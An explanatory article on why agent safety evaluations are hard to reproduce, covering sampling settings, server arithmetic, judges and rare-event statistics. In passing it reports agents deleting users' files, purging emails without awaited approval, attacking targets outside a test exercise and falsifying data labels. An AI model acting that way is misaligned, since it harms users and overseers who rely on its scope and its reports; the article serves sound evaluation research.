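# Hidden Infrastructure Variation and the Reproducibility of Agent Safety Evaluations

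## Why the same safety test can give different scores

An agent safety evaluation measures how often an AI agent does something unsafe. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or an email client and reading their results until the task ends. The evaluators write a set of test scenarios and let the agent attempt each one. The unsafe-action rate is the share of attempts that contain the unsafe act. AI companies publish these rates when they release a model, and the rates influence decisions about what the model may do and for whom. But the rate can change even when the evaluators have not changed the agent, because of random choices during text generation, the load on a server, a time limit in the test environment or an unannounced model update.

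Suppose a team writes 200 scenarios that tempt an agent to delete files without permission. The team runs each scenario once and finds deletions in 8 of them (4%). A second team runs the same scenarios on what it believes is the same agent and finds deletions in 14 (7%). The difference may be due to chance, to an unrecorded difference between the two teams' servers, or to a change in the agent that left its name the same.

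Agents do delete files outside tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped the user's home directory in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no protective isolation, because it mishandled a variable that holds the directory's path. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of agents harming users' files and found deletion in 39% of the reports. In 8% of the reports that showed whether the user had noticed the harm, the user never had.

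### What happens in one run

A run is one attempt by the agent at one scenario. The evaluators first prepare a sandbox, an isolated computer whose contents they control. *How Agents Fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of this kind. Its author fills a folder with files, gives the agent an ordinary task, and checks every tool call against patterns that mark a violation. The agent can finish the task without committing a violation. In a deletion scenario, the evaluators might ask the agent to free space on a nearly full disk where the largest files are somebody's backups.

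The scaffold, the program around the model, then builds a prompt from the task, the standing instructions and a description of the tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks the loop that follows into steps. The agent observes its environment and retrieves relevant information from its memory, the model proposes an action, a checking component validates it, and the tool executes it. Execution changes the environment and the memory, and the next turn starts from the changed versions. In the disk scenario, the agent might list the files by size on the first turn. On the second turn, the model reads that list and proposes either a question to the user or a command that deletes the backups. The full record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results is the trajectory.

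In the last step, a judge, which may be a program, a person or another language model, labels the run safe or unsafe. The label depends on what the judge examines. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a judge checking for deletions can read the commands or inspect the disk. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer infrastructure, both reviews the logged actions and separately checks that the data survived. Reading the commands may not show what was deleted, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out. If the agent deletes files through a general shell command instead of a dedicated delete tool, a rule about tool calls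 can flag the unapproved command but cannot identify the files it removed.

### Where the variation enters

Every one of these steps has some part that can differ between two runs, or between two teams, without anyone choosing it.

- Sampling comes first. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at 0 the software always takes the likeliest token.
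- Server arithmetic can change the text even at temperature 0. Servers process several users' requests together, and the grouping can alter the order of additions and so the last digits of a result. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at probability 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A tiny numerical change swaps the two, and the rest of the text follows the new word.
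- Caches store earlier work for reuse. Some hold intermediate results for text the model has already read. Others hold whole answers, and a replayed answer can pass for a second run that agrees with the first.
- Retrieval and memory decide what the agent knows at a given moment. Many systems search with an approximate index, which finds most of the closest documents but not always all of them, so a rule against deleting backups may reach the agent in one run and not in the next. Summaries can lose a rule too. In an incident that *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts, an agent purged the emails of a safety director at Meta, and she blamed the agent's summary of their conversation for dropping her instruction to wait for approval.
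- The sandbox has limits on time, memory and network access. A harmless command that runs out of time returns an error, and the agent then tries something else, which may be more drastic.
- The provider, meaning the company that serves the model, can change what stands behind a model's name. It can also put one model behind two names: Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains, and differ in their safeguards.
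- The judge, if it is a language model, is open to all of the above. Evaluators also revise their judges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards.

### Why agents magnify small differences

A small change in wording usually leaves a chatbot's answer much the same, but an agent has many more chances to turn such a change into a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one case token by token. A coding agent tried twice, at temperature 0, to make the same change to a component of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94 they diverged, and the agent went on to say in the first run that it would search for the component and in the second that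 it would check the source code. In the first run, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Two mechanisms are at work in that case. The first, which also occurs in chatbots, is that the model computes each token from all the text before it, so one changed token shifts the probabilities of everything after it. The second requires tools. A different command returns a different result, which the model treats as fact about its surroundings. In the disk scenario, a list sorted by age and a list sorted by size put different files at the top. If the agent deletes one of them, every later step starts from a disk without that file, and the agent can't undo the deletion by rewording its output.

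Longer tasks have more points at which repeated runs can diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that runs across several business applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one personnel task three times, with the applications restored to the same initial state each time, and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1. The paper attributes the spread to random sampling at a few decision points, after which an agent on a poor path may not have enough steps left to recover. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Restoring the applications rules out leftover data as a cause, but differences in the servers that ran the model could also have contributed.

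Both studies measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they acted unsafely. Runs branch regardless of what the judge counts, so branching should affect unsafe actions too, but the size of the effect may be quite different. The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs of a whole benchmark, applies only to coding agents. Not every difference in the text changes the score, either. If an agent asks permission on every path it might take, it will score zero deletions even if its wording varies between runs.

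### Noise and bias

Noise is variation that pushes some runs up and others down. It averages out over independent runs, and quadrupling the number of runs halves the typical error. For example, *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times over 32 test points. The agent passed in some runs and failed in others at 16 of those points, yet the overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 around a mean of 67.28.

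Bias shifts every run in the same direction, so repeating the test does not remove it. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office tasks with and without a written policy that tells the agent when to ask for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9% without the policy and 0.0% with it. If one team's scaffold includes such a policy and another's does not, more runs will give each team a more precise rate but will not make the two rates agree. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a larger shift when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Both comparisons changed the wording deliberately, so they show how much a fixed difference can change a rate, but not what effect a cache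 or a server has.

The same source of variation can add noise to one comparison and bias to another. When two teams run the same test, server load that rises and falls during the test adds noise to both teams' results. If one team uses a busy public service and the other uses its own idle machine, the difference in load biases the comparison. Configuration mistakes can also bias scores. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them because the original evaluations had been misconfigured. Repeating those evaluations with the same wrong setting could have produced scores that were very consistent but still wrong.

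The two deletion teams could each run their test more times. Their rates, 4% and 7%, should move closer together if the difference is noise. If a bias causes the difference, more runs will confirm the gap but won't explain it.

### What a second team can hope to reproduce

"Reproducible" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. A second team might want to get the same trajectories, token for token. It might want the same distribution of behaviour, so that the agent deletes files about as often as before, though not necessarily in the same runs. Or it might want the same conclusion, such as that the agent deletes files in fewer than 5% of scenarios.

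Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical text the default goal. They disagree with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that treats varying output at temperature 0 as a bug and has shown how to remove much of it. Their safety objection is that a single repeatable run hides rare behaviour. If an agent deletes files once in 50 runs of a scenario, a fully repeatable set-up will show a deletion every time or never, and either result misrepresents the agent. They do grant that identical text is very useful for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some audits. This division seems right, because an evaluator needs exact replay to find out why run 117 ended in a deletion, but needs the distribution of outcomes to find out how often deletions happen. Exact replay gives only one draw from that distribution.

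Two teams can measure different rates and still reach the same conclusion, as when they find 1% and 2% and both conclude that the agent's rate is under 5%. They can also reach different conclusions when sampling from exactly the same distribution, because chance can put one result above 5% and the other below it.

### Rare events and thresholds

Safety scores are more sensitive to all this than most test scores, partly because they count few events. One more or one fewer deletion changes the first team's rate by half a percentage point. If every scenario had the same independent 4% chance of a deletion, the count would typically differ from 8 by about 2.8, or a third of its value. On a test of 200 coding tasks with a 50% success rate, the count would typically differ from 100 by about 7, or 7% of its value. The safety score varies less in percentage points, but relative error matters more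 because people tend to ask whether the risk has doubled or halved.

Many unsafe acts occur much less than 4% of the time. *InfraBench* flagged 3 destructive file operations in 515 logged trials. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, both rates well under 1%. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. A team that ran that task 200 times would have about a 71% chance of seeing no falsification.

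The few events may also come from very few scenarios. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held instructions that no longer applied. In scenarios with an explicit prohibition, the agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials, but 83 of the 116 cases came from a single scenario about deleting backups. Without that scenario, the rate was 4.6%. Any hidden difference that affected behavior in that scenario would have changed the overall rate substantially.

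Developers also use these scores to make decisions about their models. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic judges its models against capability thresholds. One Mythos 5.1 score fell in the range associated with a threshold, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. When a rule has a cut-off, a small difference in score can change the decision. If the rule for the file-deleting agent were "release below 5%", the first team would release it and the second would not, because of a difference of six scenarios out of 200. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a comparison of two systems in which the statistical test correctly described the two observed runs but could not establish that the systems differed, because there were too few runs. The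 two teams testing the file-deleting agent also have only one run per scenario each.

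## Choosing temperature, seeds and reasoning effort

The two teams with the file-deleting agent should compare their sampling settings first, because a difference there can change the deletion rate on its own and costs little to remove. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

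Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible in the disk scenario. One begins a question to the user and has a score of 5, and the other begins a delete command and has a score of 2.

- At temperature 1, exp(5) is 148.4 and exp(2) is 7.4, so the agent asks with probability 95.3% and deletes with probability 4.7%.
- At temperature 0.7, the scores become 7.14 and 2.86, and the probabilities become 98.6% and 1.4%.
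- At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score. The agent always asks. This is greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the chance of a deletion by more than two-thirds, with the same model and prompt. The difference matters more when an agent faces the choice repeatedly. Over ten independent turns, the chance of at least one deletion is about 38% at temperature 1 and 13% at 0.7.

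A setting called top-p can have a larger effect still. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p and draws only from that set. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, the question in the example exceeds the limit by itself, so the agent never deletes. With top-p at 0.99, the delete command stays in the draw. Two teams could both report "temperature 1" and be measuring 4.7% and zero. (A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens.)

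The software selects tokens using a sequence of pseudorandom numbers, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence. The same seed applied to the same probabilities gives the same tokens. But the seed doesn't control the server's arithmetic, and if that arithmetic changes the probabilities slightly, the same random number can select a different token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a "best effort" to repeat a response, without a guarantee. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI has promised only "mostly consistent" output from its seed. Anthropic appears not to offer a seed, since RubyDoc.info's *Class* lists none among the request parameters for the company's Ruby library.

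Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it answers or acts. OpenAI has seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Google's equivalent is the thinking level, which its *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes as a relative allowance, not a strict number of tokens. "High" on two models may therefore mean quite different amounts of reasoning.

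Reasoning effort changes the text that precedes each action, rather than the randomness of sampling, so a difference in effort between two teams can bias their comparison. Longer reasoning might lead the agent to notice that the large files are backups, or to build a justification for deleting them, and evaluators have to measure which happens. Leaving effort unset doesn't avoid the problem, because the provider then applies a default, which it can change. The default is medium for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and high for Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud.

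### What the providers still let a user set

By late 2026, users of many leading closed models could no longer choose a temperature. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated October 21, 2026 returns an error if a request contains temperature, top-p or top-k. Earlier versions accept non-default values only for models older than Claude 4.7, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a similar rule for Amazon's cloud, where temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. Effort remains adjustable on many models, but Anthropic's *Release notes* state that users of Claude Opus 5.5 can't switch off its thinking.

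OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so temperature and top-p are unavailable on those two models. An evaluator who wants temperature 0 on GPT-6 Luna must turn reasoning off, and the result won't describe an agent that reasons before it acts.

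Google ignores all three sampling settings on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error for them in later generations. For more deterministic output, it recommends a system instruction with explicit rules. Anthropic also directs developers to prompting. Prompting may suit product developers, but it is a poor substitute for sampling settings in a safety evaluation, because new instructions change the agent under test. For example, a rule strict enough to make the agent treat every full disk the same way might also stop the deletions the evaluators were trying to count.

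An ignored setting is worse for an evaluator than a rejected one, since nothing in the results shows that it had no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the company, which routes requests to many models, ignores temperature for Claude Sonnet 5. Software on the user's side can also lose the value. Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* describes a bug, since fixed, in a framework for building agents. The code treated an explicit 0 as unset, so "temperature 0" tests of Claude on the affected version ran at the default of about 1. Evaluators can check for this by asking the model for a random word twenty times at temperature 0. If the words vary widely, the setting probably never reached the model.

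The choice of temperature therefore arises mainly for open-weight models, which evaluators can run on their own servers, and for some older or non-reasoning closed models. It also arises for the judge if it is one of these models.

### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much temperature and seed change a model's refusals. It tested chat models on one harmful request at a time, without tools, so its results cover refusals but not the actions of agents.

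Larsen took four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds at each, which made 20 responses per prompt and 70,080 in total. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen then computed a Safety Stability Index for each prompt p:

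SSI(p) = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

The index is the largest n divided by N, where N is the number of responses to a prompt and each n is the number with a given label. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial responses and 7 compliant ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt whose 20 responses all have the same label scores 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8.

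A prompt flips if its responses don't all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped, first across all 20 responses and then across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Model | All 20 responses | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
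| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Mean | 24.9 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.4 |

The headline range of 18–28% needs careful interpretation because it comes from the column for all 20 responses, which mixes four temperatures. An ordinary evaluation would not do this. That column also has more responses per prompt than the others, which gives more chances for one to differ. The stability index, which is less sensitive to a single odd response, changed much less. Its mean fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

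The number of labels also affects the flip rate, and many agent evaluations record only safe or unsafe. When Larsen merged partial responses with compliance, the mean flip rate across all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging them with refusals, the more lenient rule, lowered it to 11.4%, which is still high for a test that most people run once.

Larsen tested the reliability of a single run for one model only, Llama 3.1 8B, by comparing the label of one randomly chosen response with the majority label. A larger Llama model served as the judge. The two labels agreed 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three responses raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of a single run, because the response being checked also counts toward the majority.

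A majority label is also an odd target for a safety test, because risk depends on how often the model complies with dangerous requests. If a model complies with such a request in 4 responses out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", and a single run that produces a compliant response counts as a mistake.

Some of the flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 prompts, yet the judge assigned mixed labels to 9 of them. So at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0, or 11%, were judge noise. The true share could be much higher, because a judge equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts would give mixed labels to about 51, though prompts that always draw the same text may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such prompts. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably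 contributed. Larsen also recomputed the flip rate using only responses on which both judges agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may also discard borderline responses that really did differ, so the drop does not measure judge noise.

Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the copyright-related ones were unstable, compared with 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Agent evaluations full of ambiguous permissions may be unstable like the copyright prompts, and far less stable than evaluations full of blatant sabotage.

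Model size also limits how far this finding generalizes. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At temperature 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same answer at least nine times for 50% of the questions, while a 70-billion-parameter one did so for 94%. Large models may also be more consistent in their refusals. But an agent makes many choices in a run, while answering a multiple-choice question takes only one, so it isn't safe to assume that large agents are consistent.

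### The dispute over temperature 0

Testing at temperature 0 needs fewer runs. One greedy response gave Larsen's majority label for Llama more often than three responses did at temperature 1. This helps when each run means preparing a sandbox and paying for a long trajectory. Greedy decoding also makes two versions of an agent easier to compare, because if the server is repeatable, a different trajectory must come from something the developers changed. Temperature may matter little for ranking models, though it may still matter for a safety threshold, which applies to the score. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, that the ranking of models held across temperatures, roles, topics and languages, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

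The 98.7% figure measures how well one greedy response predicts other greedy responses, not how well it predicts what people will see if they run the model at temperature 1.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues on statistical grounds against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. He divides the variance of a score into within-scenario variance (the variation among repeated runs of one scenario) and between-scenario variance (the variation among scenarios in their true rates). Repeating the same scenarios reduces only the within-scenario variance. He warns that temperature 0 may turn within-scenario variance into between-scenario variance.

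His example is a true/false test that the model answers with a single token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

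A team that asks each question once gains nothing from using temperature 1, because the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, the same as at temperature 0. With four answers per question at temperature 1, the total variance falls to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, and with many answers it approaches 1/12. At temperature 0, it stays at 1/4 however many times the team repeats the test.

The mean doesn't change in that example, since as many questions round up as round down. In a variant, Miller lets the chance of a correct answer run from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 0, three-quarters of the questions then round up, which raises the mean score from 2/3 to 3/4 and the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Temperature 0 makes a single pass through the test slightly less noisy (a variance of 3/16 instead of 2/9), but it gives the wrong average.

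Temperature 0 in effect rounds the probability of each choice to 0 or 1, which especially distorts estimates of rare events. If each of 200 scenarios depended on one yes-or-no choice with a 4% chance of deletion, a team would expect about 8 deletions at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0.

Real tasks involve many tokens, so the rounding is less tidy. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, sampled four models on code, mathematics and questions about what people believe, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They describe success at temperature 0 as all or nothing when no outside source of randomness remains. Some questions that the models fail at temperature 0 become easy with very little randomness, so greedy decoding can produce an outcome that is unusual at nearby temperatures. Unsafe actions could follow the same pattern,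 though the study measured only success.

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare unsafe outputs. Larsen's data show that one refusal may be weak evidence that a model will refuse the same prompt again. Of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, 454 produced at least one compliant response. For the median pair among these, a persistent user could expect to need two attempts to get compliance.

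But greedy decoding can err in either direction, so "systematically" is too strong. Suppose an agent's first word is "remove" with probability 0.4, "ask" with 0.3 or "check" with 0.3, and only "remove" leads to a deletion. The agent deletes files in 40% of runs at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature 0. Compliance in Larsen's study was also lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the text became less coherent. Only runs at the deployed setting can show which way greedy decoding errs.

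Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that debugging and audits still need exact replay. If an evaluator removes one line from the prompt to see whether it caused a deletion, and the sampling changes too, the evaluator can't tell which change affected the result. But Joshi and colleagues add that exact repetition is a risk once a model is in use, because an attack that works once will work every time.

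On a server with repeatable arithmetic, evaluators can replay a run at temperature 1 if they recorded its seed. They can therefore draw 50 varied runs and still step through any one of them, so the arguments for sampling and for greedy decoding conflict less than they seem to. Greedy decoding is still simpler to replay, because it doesn't depend on the order in which the software uses its random numbers.

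### A rule for choosing

To estimate risk, evaluators should use the temperature, top-p and reasoning effort that people will use when running the agent, and repeat each scenario with different seeds or, where there is no seed, with fresh requests. This agrees with Miller, who allows changing the temperature when the new temperature is the thing under study. If users will run the agent at temperature 0, evaluators should too. If users can choose between low and high effort, evaluators should report a separate rate for each level or state which level the rate covers.

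Greedy decoding is the better default for replay, debugging and checks after an update, but its results belong in a separate line of the report. If the first deletion team finds a rate of 4% at the deployed temperature of 1 and 0.5% with greedy decoding, the average of 2.25% is not the agent's rate at either setting.

The team should report each rate with the values it sent, any defaults that applied, and whether the provider accepted, ignored or rejected each setting. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the team will have to list greedy decoding as "not available", so an auditor will need to work from the stored trajectories.

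## Making the inference server repeatable

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that an evaluator can replay a run exactly only if the server's arithmetic repeats as well as the sampling. The arithmetic often doesn't repeat, because the order in which a server adds numbers can change from one request to the next.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. The exact sum is 1242. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the same happens with the other two 4s, so the result is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1230, but the second pair gives 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not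 equal a + (b + c).

Three digits is close to what real servers use. Many run models in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078. If one of them is added to the 1 first, both are lost to rounding and the sum is exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result.

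### From server load to a different token

A server processes waiting requests together in a batch, whose size varies with the load. For each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, the graphics processor (GPU) runs a small program called a kernel. The kernel divides the work among many cores, and the best division depends on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If only one row arrives, the kernel splits it between the cores and adds the two partial sums, as (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, and each core adds its rows from left to right. With the numbers above, the same row would sum to 1240 when it arrives alone and 1230 when it arrives with three others.

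A model's token scores come from many such sums, so a change in batch size can shift the scores slightly. Usually the most likely token stays the same and the text doesn't change, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different server configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

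Once two runs of the same request differ by a token, the rest of their outputs rarely match. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under ordinary load. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs differed again almost immediately after it.

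### The dispute about concurrent threads

A common explanation for this variation is the timing of threads, the strands of work that a GPU runs at the same time. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the additions happen in whatever order the threads finish. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to thread scheduling.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) rejects this account. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit, even though the GPU used floating-point numbers and many threads. Adding to a shared total in order of arrival (an "atomic add") causes random variation, but kernels rarely need it when a model generates text, because there are usually enough rows to keep every core busy with whole rows. If a kernel splits a row, it can combine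 the partial sums in a fixed order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return the same results, but from one user's point of view, the set of other people's requests varies.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If thread timing were responsible, running the agent on an idle private machine wouldn't help, but if batch size is responsible, keeping it constant should be enough.

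The evidence mostly supports He, with at least one exception. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent prompts one at a time, with nothing else in the batch, to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Nvidia H100 GPU, using greedy decoding. One set-up produced two different texts in four runs, and another produced three different texts in three runs. In one case a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step BF16 allows at that size, and another token overtook it. The variation stopped when Qi and colleagues switched off both the default attention kernel, which comes from Nvidia's cuDNN library, and a reduced-precision setting. They didn't establish which operation inside the kernel caused the variation. An evaluator who runs one request at a time should therefore still repeat a few prompts to check that the output is stable.

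### Fixing the order of the sums

Batch invariance means that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Each kernel must add up a given request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Operations that treat every number separately already satisfy this, so He had to change only the three that involve sums.

- Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. The invariant kernel always gives a whole list to one core. When there are few requests, some cores stand idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.
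- Matrix multiplication produces each output as a sum of products. Standard libraries switch between several ways of dividing that sum, and even between different hardware instructions, as the batch grows. He compiled one configuration and used it for every size, at a cost of about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's library.
- Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sum grows with the text. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 on a quiet server and into a different number of blocks on a busy one. The invariant kernel fixes the size of the blocks instead of their number. With blocks of 256, it always makes three full ones and one of 232. The order must also stay the same whether the server has just read the earlier text or has kept its intermediate results in a cache.

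He tested the result on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". At temperature 0 and with standard kernels, the model produced 80 different texts across 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common text appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

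The figure of 80 comes from one prompt on one model, so it doesn't generalize. But the split at token 103 shows how identical runs can disagree about a rare event. If the 8 completions had begun a delete command and the other 992 a question, a team that ran the scenario once at temperature 0 would almost certainly have recorded the agent as safe, while another team with the same settings could have recorded a deletion.

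Invariance slows inference. On one GPU with a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, 55 seconds with the first invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The developers of SGLang, the other main open-source server, built on He's kernels within weeks. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of three attention kernels. In its tests, 50 trials gave up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

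### How much the answers change

Different wording matters to a safety evaluation only if it leads to different actions. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding throughout. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%), and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Changes from wrong to right largely offset changes from right to wrong in the average, so stable accuracy does not show that a model's trajectories are repeatable.

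In the test closest to what an agent does, Qi and colleagues took 188 requests from a public test in which models call software functions, and 2 of the generated calls changed when the shape of the batch changed. That is about 1%, but an agent may make dozens of calls in a run. If each call had an independent 1% chance of changing, about 40% of runs with 50 calls would contain at least one changed call. Many such changes would be harmless, and the test didn't measure safety. Later experiments directly test whether batching also changes refusals.

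Yuan and colleagues measured how accuracy varies when the hardware changes as well. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. Each model ran under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated all the runs in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits than BF16. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the problem sets.

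| Problems and format | DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the figure of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three of them. The same model varied by about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Safety evaluations are often more like AIME'24, because a few scenarios can account for most of the unsafe actions.

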